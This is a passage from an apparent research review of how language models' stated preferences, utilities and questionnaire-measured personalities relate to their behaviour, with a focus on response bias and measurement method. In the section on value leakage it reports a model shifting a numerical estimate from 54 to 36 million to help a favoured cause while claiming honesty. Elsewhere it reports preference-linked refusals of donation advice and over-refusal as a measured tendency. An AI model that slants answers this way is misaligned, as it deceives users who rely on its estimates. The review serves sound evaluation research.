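where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5. The square root is 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

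The Bradley-Terry formula behind Elo ratings is similar, but it uses a logistic curve and has no separate variance for each option. The Thurstonian version can therefore represent an outcome that a model is unusually inconsistent about.

### What coherent choices show

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more coherently. The largest models' choices among three outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

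The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that two ways of asking about preferences agree. But the model is still only stating a preference, so the result doesn't show how it behaves during other tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. They call for a research programme, utility engineering, to analyse these utilities and change the undesirable ones.

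Coherence alone is weak evidence of goals. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank 36 entities alphabetically to check that they could follow ranking instructions, and they did so almost perfectly. Choices based on alphabetical order never form a cycle and fit a utility function very well, but they don't show that the models want more of the things that come first in the alphabet. A model may similarly apply a familiar standard, such as that saving more lives is better, whenever a question asks for a preference.

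The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a unit of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A mild preference can produce a ratio that large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.3 for both countries and b is 0.69 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives (e^(0.69/0.3)). But if both outcomes have a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 75% of the time. For a given preference, the exchange rate is more extreme when the model's choices depend less on the number of lives.

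### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains covered lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth covered political policies. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

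Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve because three of the domains combine a group with a number, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for the policies, which have no such numbers.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. In one prompt, the model enters an essay competition and learns that, if it wins, a sponsor will fund a programme expected to save 60 giant pandas. It then writes 250 to 400 words on whether cities should give up street parking for bike lanes.

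Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and GPT-5 mini judged 8,400 pairs of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. Leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

More than half of the pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the rate to about 50.6%. The interval doesn't exclude a small effect, but its upper end is only 3.6 points above an even split.

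The researchers did not match the numbers within pairs, so the promised outcomes often differed enormously, such as 1,000 lives against one. The null result therefore covers ordinary preferences, such as saving more people, as well as the questionable ones about nationality or religion. A larger difference in utility did not reliably make the preferred side more likely to win. Each additional unit multiplied its odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.

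### What the controls rule out

This result would mean little if the tasks didn't allow for better writing, the judges couldn't recognise it, or the models ignored the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations with three other contrasts.

| Contrast | Wins for the side named first, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
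| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort contrast, both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, and one of them also told the model to use "the maximum care and effort available". Texts written with this instruction won easily, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Texts written for the preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with texts written under the hospital prompt without the instruction, so the models were probably not already doing their best for those outcomes.

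In the harmful contrast, the sponsor promised to fund something like research on bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. Quality fell even after the researchers excluded refusals, so the sentence about the sponsor did affect the models' responses. The role contrast shows that a much subtler cue can also change quality.

The effort instruction also made the texts longer, by about 66 words in the incident reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But length doesn't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers adjusted for it, a separate model's ratings were still higher for the depth of the essays' arguments and the fluency of the translations.

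According to Ackerman's post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where forcefully telling a model to try hard made no difference, and then looked for writing tasks where it did. This is a sensible way to find a sensitive test, but it means that 76.8% overstates the effect on a typical task.

### What the controls leave open

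A reader of the post raised the possibility that the models didn't believe anyone would save the pandas. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning suggested belief much more often than suspicion.

The harmful contrast is only partial evidence that the models believed the sponsor was real. Safety training might make a model write less whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, even if the model thinks the sponsor is fictional. The models' written reasoning is more relevant, but it is available only for a repeat of the essay task, since the main experiment had reasoning turned off. A more direct test would be to ask the models how likely the sponsor was to pay and check whether their answers affected the result.

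Outcomes might also affect quality mainly when a model dislikes them. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility differences, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this advantage came entirely from the policies, apparently because the models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund a policy they ranked low. Most of the models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion among the lowest. The models wrote no better for preferred policies than for prompts that promised nothing.

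A model could also prefer one outcome and still do equally good work for both, as a professional translator might for two clients. Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much better people would write for the pandas.

They conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence of desires that motivate a model. The evidence supports this fairly strongly for the quality of writing in these seven models, which did not include the most capable ones available. But a model could also act on a preference in ways other than working harder, such as slanting its advice.

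### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had five unnamed frontier models choose one entity from each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities, and computed Elo scores from the choices. The models also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

In separate conversations, a user asked each model either which of two entities to donate to or how to divide $100,000 among all 36. Nobody told the models to follow their own preferences, but when asking about pairs, the user acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which might have encouraged them to.

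| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Positive in two models, negative in one, no relation in two |
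| Success on agentic tasks | No evidence of a relation |

The models' advice about pairs matched their paired preference choices slightly better than their direct rankings did. This suggests that the two paired questions are nearly the same question. A model may well apply one standard when asked which charity it prefers and which a user should support. The division of money has a different format, so its lower correlations are probably a better guide to how well the preferences predict advice.

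The refusals are more surprising, because none of the preference questions are about refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a recommendation, up to 100. When three of the models refused, they called the choice a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time for the most preferred quarter of entities, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred quarter. However, an entity's controversial work might lead a model both to rank it low and to refuse to discuss it, in which case the preference would predict the refusals without causing them.

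For the reading test, the models answered yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. They were told in the prompt that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. On the larger set of 9,427 questions, accuracy correlated with preference at 0.55 in one model and 0.64 in another. A third had a correlation of −0.24, which was statistically significant only on a smaller set of questions.

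These correlations can be high even though the differences in accuracy were small. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error over BoolQ's 9,427 questions is about 0.3 percentage points, so the test can rank entities by differences too small for users to notice. The agentic benchmarks, GAIA and Cybench, contain far fewer problems, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ could easily have gone undetected there.

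The donation correlations are across entities within one model, whereas the link between LitmusValues rankings and HarmBench scores is across different models. General differences between models, such as how much safety training each received, therefore can't explain the donation results.

### Inferring costs from medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions when the results were uncertain. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients in four medical domains: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

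The same decision can have different explanations. A model that rules out heart disease may think the illness unlikely, or may not mind missing it. The researchers therefore asked separately for the probability p that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three decisions are:

- (1 − p) × cFP for diagnosing the illness, where cFP is the cost of a false alarm
- p × cFN for ruling it out, where cFN is the cost of a missed illness
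- cD for deferring.

A multinomial logit model, a common discrete-choice model in economics, turns the expected cost L of each decision into a probability:

P(a) = e^(−L(a)) / Σ e^(−L)

The sum covers all three decisions. Suppose p is 0.2, a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 5 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected costs are 0.8 for diagnosing, 1 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model defers about 43% of the time. If the costs were ten times as large, it would defer about 95% of the time. The overall size of the costs reflects how consistently the model picks the decision with the lowest expected cost, and the ratios between them reflect its priorities. Yamin and colleagues therefore report only the ratios.

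They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
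| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs did better for every model, but they had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some domains. A high cost for mistakes matches such decisions well without showing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

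Predicting how a model responds to new instructions is a harder test. The researchers told the models which costs to use, and calculated how much the losses would fall if a model adopted those costs and kept its beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the predictions explained about 31% of the variance. Using costs fitted to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91, which suggests that most of the error arose because the models didn't fully adopt the costs they were given. The second calculation isn't a forecast, because it uses decisions made after the instruction.

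Another prompt gave the models the true probability of illness. If a model's costs stayed the same, better probabilities would improve its decisions by a predictable amount. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The models acted as if deferring was more costly when the prompt included a probability, so the costs fitted to one prompt did not apply to another prompt about the same patients.

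### Predicting moves in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) separates a model's preferences from its mistakes. In a game of several rounds, a model may contribute little to a shared fund because it is selfish or because it doesn't plan ahead. A method that assumes perfect planning would misclassify poor planning as selfishness.

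The researchers score each result of a game by

U = (1/10) × {θm × [(1 − θa) × X + θa × Y] − θeq × |X − Y| + θenv × E}

where X is the model's payoff, Y its partner's payoff and E the effect on the environment. The weights represent concern for money (θm), the share of that concern directed at the partner (θa), dislike of inequality (θeq) and concern for the environment (θenv).

Suppose a model has weights of 0.5 for money, 0 for the partner's share, 0.3 for equality and 0.2 for the environment. An outcome that gives the model 14 and the partner 6, with no environmental effect, scores 0.46. An equal split of 10 each with an environmental benefit of 4 scores 0.58, so the model prefers it despite earning less.

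A second set of parameters describes how reliably the model acts on these scores. With a precision of 10, the model picks the better of the two results in a single choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10 × 0.12)), or about 77%. If it also picks at random 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 74%. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning, less weight on later rounds and a habit of repeating the previous move.

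Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and using a limited resource. The models also completed 15 choice tests, most of them established instruments from behavioural economics. The researchers varied the models' preferences with 24 persona prompts, including one for a persona that cared only about its own payoff.

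Preferences fitted to the 15 tests didn't consistently predict the models' moves in the games, but preferences fitted to one game had some predictive value in the other two. The models had the same persona prompts throughout, so even an explicit description of what to value didn't make their choices in the tests agree with their choices in the games. The games may predict each other partly because they are similar, since all three involve dividing ten tokens per round while a partner follows a known rule.

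### Which behaviours the choices predict

Preferences measured by choice predict a model's other answers when those answers also select or recommend one of the options, as in donation advice. They also predict some refusals. They have little or no measured effect on how well a model writes, and no consistent effect on its accuracy or its success at agentic tasks. In medicine and games, preferences fitted to decisions in one setting can help predict decisions in another, but only when the settings are fairly similar.

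One possible explanation is that a preference has more influence when the model's answer directly determines the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that helped the good cause.

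In one run, an estimate below 40 million spots would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then lowered its estimate in several steps to 36 million while claiming to be honest. The model only had to give a different number to win this bet, whereas the essay competition required extra effort and beating other entrants.

The researchers inferred the models' values from the estimates themselves, so the bet doesn't test a separately measured preference. In another experiment, they measured preferences separately by asking models how much they liked various leisure activities. Then, in a new conversation, they asked the models to pick randomly between two activities for an undecided user. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher, so their stated preferences predicted choices that should have been unrelated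 to them.

Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This need not conflict with the writing results, because the transfer itself benefits the recipient, whereas a good essay about bike lanes helps pandas only if a sponsor keeps its promise.

The estimation task could separate these explanations. Researchers could promise a model that they will donate to its preferred cause if its estimate exceeds a threshold, and in another condition promise the same donation if the estimate is accurate. If estimates rose in the first condition but accuracy did not improve in the second, that would suggest that preferences affect which answer a model gives but not how carefully it works.

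## Response bias in fixed-option tests

Response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers or the letter A, is one reason answers to fixed-option questions can fail to predict other behaviour. Two well-known studies used fixed-option tests and found stable personalities in language models, but later work gives reasons to doubt that such scores reflect differences between models.

### The case for stable personalities

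Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-statement IPIP-NEO and the 44-statement Big Five Inventory. To produce enough variation for statistical analysis, they ran each model under 1,250 prompts, one for each combination of 50 short biographies, five introductory phrases and five versions of the response scale.

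The larger instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) did well. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than its correlations between different traits. The researchers required a difference of at least 0.40. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, the average correlation was 0.59 and the difference was 0.15. The Llama 2 base models had correlations near zero. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

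These correlations describe how one model's answers vary between prompts, so they don't show that two models differ in personality. The two questionnaires and the 11 further tests used as outside criteria all rely on self-ratings, whereas Campbell and Fiske's design calls for methods that differ more.

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test that asks models to make decisions instead of describing themselves. It has 8,000 scenarios covering the Big Five and three "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each scenario has four options, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it. In one scenario, a user walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. The options include starting solo walks and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class.

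GPT-4 scored 86 for agreeableness and Claude Sonnet scored 87, while four base models averaged 66.7. The error bars were small because each trait had 1,000 scenarios. Lee and colleagues concluded that models have distinct and consistent personalities.

The models' answers are consistent on average but often vary between scenarios. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description of a trait, and for agreeableness the models' five answers split three to two in 51.9% of cases. Five coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time. Answers on narcissism were much steadier, and all five agreed in 61.2% of cases. Lee and colleagues note that people also behave differently in different situations, but that can't explain why swapping the positions of the high and low options changed 33.5% of answers on the Big Five scenarios and 28.2% on the dark-trait ones. For the older questionnaires,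 the figure was 62% or more.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues tested how much of a model's apparent profile comes from response bias. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models 29 instruments, five from the IPIP-NEO for the Big Five traits and 24 for attitudes to risk. The risk instruments included questionnaires and behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries. For comparison, they used existing data from 20,993 people who had taken the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who had taken the risk instruments.

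Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, as "I worry about things" does for neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. They model a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b pushes every answer in the same direction regardless of the keying, and ε is random noise.

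On average, the noise cancels out. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items is R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Take two respondents on a five-point scale, where m is 3.

| Respondent | Mean forward answer | Mean reverse answer | Trait | Bias |
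|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The first respondent agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool, so its answers show a tendency to agree but no particular neuroticism. The second agrees that it worries and denies that it keeps its cool, as a neurotic person would. Both would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

Meyer and colleagues define a test's response orthogonality as the proportion of items for which trait and bias point in opposite directions. A test with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is fully orthogonal.

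### What the models' answers reflect

Across a group of respondents, the covariance of the forward mean F and the reverse mean R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Their correlation ρ is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

| Trait | Correlation in 56 models | Correlation in 20,993 people | Share due to bias in models | Share due to bias in people |
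|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 | 87% | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 | 82% | 13% |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 | 90% | 13% |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 | 81% | 16% |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 | 84% | 9% |

Response bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations are between +0.55 and +0.74, and bias still accounts for about 78% to 87% of the variation.

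These percentages describe differences between respondents. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, bias would explain all the differences between them, even though each had a clear trait. But Meyer and colleagues found that most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint of the scale, which doesn't fit well with the models sharing a strong trait.

The source of the bias is unclear. Training a model to please users might explain a lean towards agreeing, but some models in the study leaned towards disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". The bias wasn't random, since each model's lean was fairly stable within a questionnaire, though less stable between questionnaires and tasks.

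The trait estimate can also reflect a tendency to give socially approved answers. A model that has learned this tendency will deny that it worries and claim to stay calm, and both answers lower its estimated neuroticism. Reverse-keyed items don't remove this bias. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that it could shift scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations.

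### How bias produces high reliability

Response bias alone can produce a high Cronbach's alpha, and reverse-keyed items can reveal when this has happened. Suppose the models in a group don't differ in the trait, and bias and noise have equal variance. Any two forward-keyed items then have a correlation of 0.5, and a test of ten such items has an alpha of 0.91.

If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed and we reverse their scores, 20 of the 45 pairs of items have the same keying and a correlation of 0.5, while the other 25 have a correlation of −0.5. The average correlation is about −0.06 and alpha falls to −1.11, although the models' habits haven't changed.

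The real data have this pattern. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

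The choice of prompt or scoring method does not explain this result, and neither does negation in the items. The result held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Because models often handle negation badly, the researchers also repeated the forward-reverse comparison on the IPIP-NEO without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and the correlations hardly changed.

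Meyer and colleagues say that published reliability figures, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues, need to be rechecked. But a shared tendency to agree does not easily explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found on the IPIP-NEO, because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. More likely, the two studies measured different kinds of variation. The biographies may have led one model to express different levels of a trait, while different models in their default settings varied mostly in bias.

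Reliability statistics under persona prompts can also be misleadingly high because models tend to answer more coherently than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, where 37 models answered questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees. The models also used a narrower range of answers, with an average standard deviation within a questionnaire of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the employees.

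### Making a profile by choosing items

If a share p of the items in a test is reverse-keyed, the expected score after the usual reversal is

θ + (1 − 2p) × b

The first respondent in the example above, with a trait of 3 and a bias of +1, would score 4 on a test without reverse-keyed items, 3.5 if a quarter of the items were reverse-keyed, 3 on a balanced test and 2 if all of them were reverse-keyed. Someone could therefore make this respondent look neurotic or calm by changing the share of reverse-keyed items, even if every item were a good question about neuroticism.

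Meyer and colleagues measured the effect of response bias by scoring forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately on the instruments that had both. The two profiles were nearly the same for the average person, with a mean bias of 0.09. The mean bias was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 were among the models whose profiles differed substantially between the two sets of items.

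Reverse-keying close to half the items keeps most of the bias out of the score. On the IPIP-NEO, 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed (p = 0.45), so only a tenth of the bias enters the score. In short questionnaires where agreement always means more of the trait, all of it does.

### Choices labelled A and B

Behavioural tasks have the same problem if the risky lottery always has the same label. The two formulas also work for choices if B counts as 1 and A as 0, which makes the midpoint 0.5. Suppose a model picks B in 90% of the problems where B is risky and in 70% of those where A is risky. Its estimated preference for risk is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.7)/2, or 0.6, and its bias towards B is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − 0.5, or 0.3. The model is slightly inclined to take risks and strongly inclined to pick B. If B had always been the risky option, the model would have appeared to choose risk 90% of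 the time.

Meyer and colleagues found more bias on the risk instruments (mean 0.51) than on the personality questionnaire (mean 0.30). Part of the difference may come from the Decisions from Description task, where the position of the risky option is correlated with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A model that tended to choose the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses would look biased on this task even if the labels had no effect on its choices.

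A test's format affects a model's choices most when the model's preference is weak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented pairs of options in two mirrored layouts and counted how often a model picked the same position in both.

| Type of choice | Same slot picked in both layouts |
|---|---|
| One option is better in every respect | 0% |
| Each option is better in some respect | 14% |
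| The options are equally good | 42% |

A model choosing at random would pick the same slot half the time, so the last figure may partly reflect indifference. But the middle row covers the kind of choice that most preference tests use. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, about the rate expected if position alone decided one trial in eight and the rest split evenly. The rate rose to about 65% when the products were otherwise hard to tell apart.

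These results make it risky to infer a model's preferences from a single layout, as in LitmusValues.

### What swapping repairs

Swapping the two options and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for a slot, but it doesn't recover the answers the model would have given without that preference. Suppose position determines a third of a model's answers, and the model picks the agreeable option in 90% of the rest. Its average score is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 77%. An equally agreeable model that ignored position would score 90%. TRAIT averages scores over two arrangements of the options, which largely protects them against a preference for particular letters, but differences between models may still partly reflect how often position determined the answer.

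When a test has many options, researchers can rotate them so that each appears equally often in every position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) did this with ten options and 17 models and found only a mild preference for the first position in the combined results.

Swapping the contents of A and B changes both the letter and the position of each option, so it doesn't show which one influenced the model's choice. Researchers can separate the two effects by moving the letters without moving the options. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence from such a test that letters usually matter more, although *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found that a judge comparing images still favoured the first one when codes replaced the letters. Where a model's probabilities are available, a method called PriDe permutes the options in a small sample of questions to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless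 of content, then uses that estimate to correct the remaining answers (*Bits or permutations?*, 2026).

Rating scales need a different remedy. Reversing the numbers, so that 1 means "strongly agree", reveals a preference for high numbers but not for the word "agree". Reversing the scale for every item also leaves all the items keyed in the same direction, and Meyer and colleagues found that it didn't solve the problem. They suggest reversing it for only half of the items, which would take less work than writing new reverse-keyed statements, but they haven't tested this.

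Models' survey answers may reflect little beyond the format of the questions. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), when researchers adjusted the answers for the order and labels of the options, the answers moved towards the uniform distribution that random answering would produce.

### Survey answers that change with the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied response bias in surveys of cultural values. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the response scale or changed whether the model answered with a number or in words. Neither change affects a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. Two researchers using different formats could therefore match the same model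 to different countries.

The models also rated pairs of cover letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions, as did asking for separate ratings instead of a comparison. These changes to the prompt are less trivial than reversing a scale, because thinking about a letter first may be a good reason to judge it differently.

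Khan and colleagues then retested the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking depends on the forced choice and may not be a deep bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a simple preference for one position can't explain the ranking. It may reflect a slight lean that GPT-4o never expresses when it can answer neutrally. The experiment is good evidence that the exchange rates don't describe what GPT-4o would answer if it could decline to choose, but it doesn't show whether the forced or the neutral answers would better predict the model's behaviour. Khan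 and colleagues say their work doesn't mean that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### Whether the models have dispositions

Meyer and colleagues' results apply best to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which made up 46 of the 56 models they tested. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for reliable correlations, and the researchers presented the items to them in only one way.

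The study also treats each model in its default settings as one respondent and covers only personality and risk. The instruments were written for people, and statements such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model. A model may tend to pick a particular number or letter because the item does not apply to it.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles models get from such instruments are largely artifacts of measurement. They warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions. Their data can't show whether the instruments are unsuitable or the models lack stable human-like traits. They also accept that post-training may create real tendencies, either on purpose, as with helpfulness, or as a side effect, as with sycophancy.

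A different design found stable differences between models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality, arousal and association with gender. They split the variation in 74.9 million ratings into how the models rated each word in common, each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association.

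A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models. Some of these differences between models could still be a response style, because a model that used the ends of the scale more than others would deviate on particular words without leaning in either direction overall. Kriegmair and Wulff haven't yet tested whether these differences predict what the models do in other tasks.

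## Self-reports, judges and human raters compared on 25 models

Most of the questionnaires that have failed to predict models' behaviour were meant for people, and a statement about parties may fail because it doesn't apply to a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with a questionnaire about things that models do, such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. People and judges then rated the same models' answers to ordinary messages.

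### Statements written for models

The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras started from 12 tendencies described in earlier research, including sycophancy, hedging and excessive apology. For each tendency, he wrote 20 statements for the models to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and five scenarios, each with four possible responses, making 300 items in all.

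The statements describe behaviour rather than feelings, and they leave out "always" and "never", which tend to get the same answer from every model. They are also worded so that agreeing with one doesn't mean admitting a fault. For example, one statement describes the model as declining requests "that others might consider acceptable", rather than as refusing unnecessarily.

Each model answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements and kept 100 of them in five groups.

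| Factor | Statements | Content of one statement | What the raters later judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Treats each interaction as a single question and answer (scored by disagreement) | Whether the reply addressed the user's specific situation |
| Deference | 26 | Re-examines the evidence when challenged (scored by disagreement) | Whether the reply deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement |
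| Guardedness | 16 | Would rather refuse too much than too little | Whether the reply held back from fully engaging |
| Boldness | 10 | Takes creative risks when a conventional answer is available | Whether the reply took an original approach |
| Verbosity | 19 | Often writes a preamble before the direct answer | Whether the reply gave more information than the user asked for |

Contreras chose the number of factors partly by judgement. A standard statistical rule gave 19, but he settled on five because they were easier to interpret and reappeared when he split the 30 runs in half. Dropping OpenAI's four models changed the verbosity factor considerably, so a different selection of models might have produced somewhat different traits.

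### The answers and their raters

Each model also answered 20 casual messages five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. In one message, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In others, users ask when the Roman Empire fell or request a name for an accounting department's kickball team.

The 151 human raters gave 906 ratings on a subset of 300 answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 acted as judges and scored the full set of answers on the same five statements, but no judge rated a model from its own provider. Contreras also computed measures that need no rater, such as the number of words and disclaimers in each answer.

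The statements the raters judged are narrower than the factors. For instance, the responsiveness factor covers how a model treats instructions and whether it ends with a question, while the raters judged only whether the reply fitted the user's situation. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between self-reports and ratings.

### A reliable questionnaire that barely tracks human ratings

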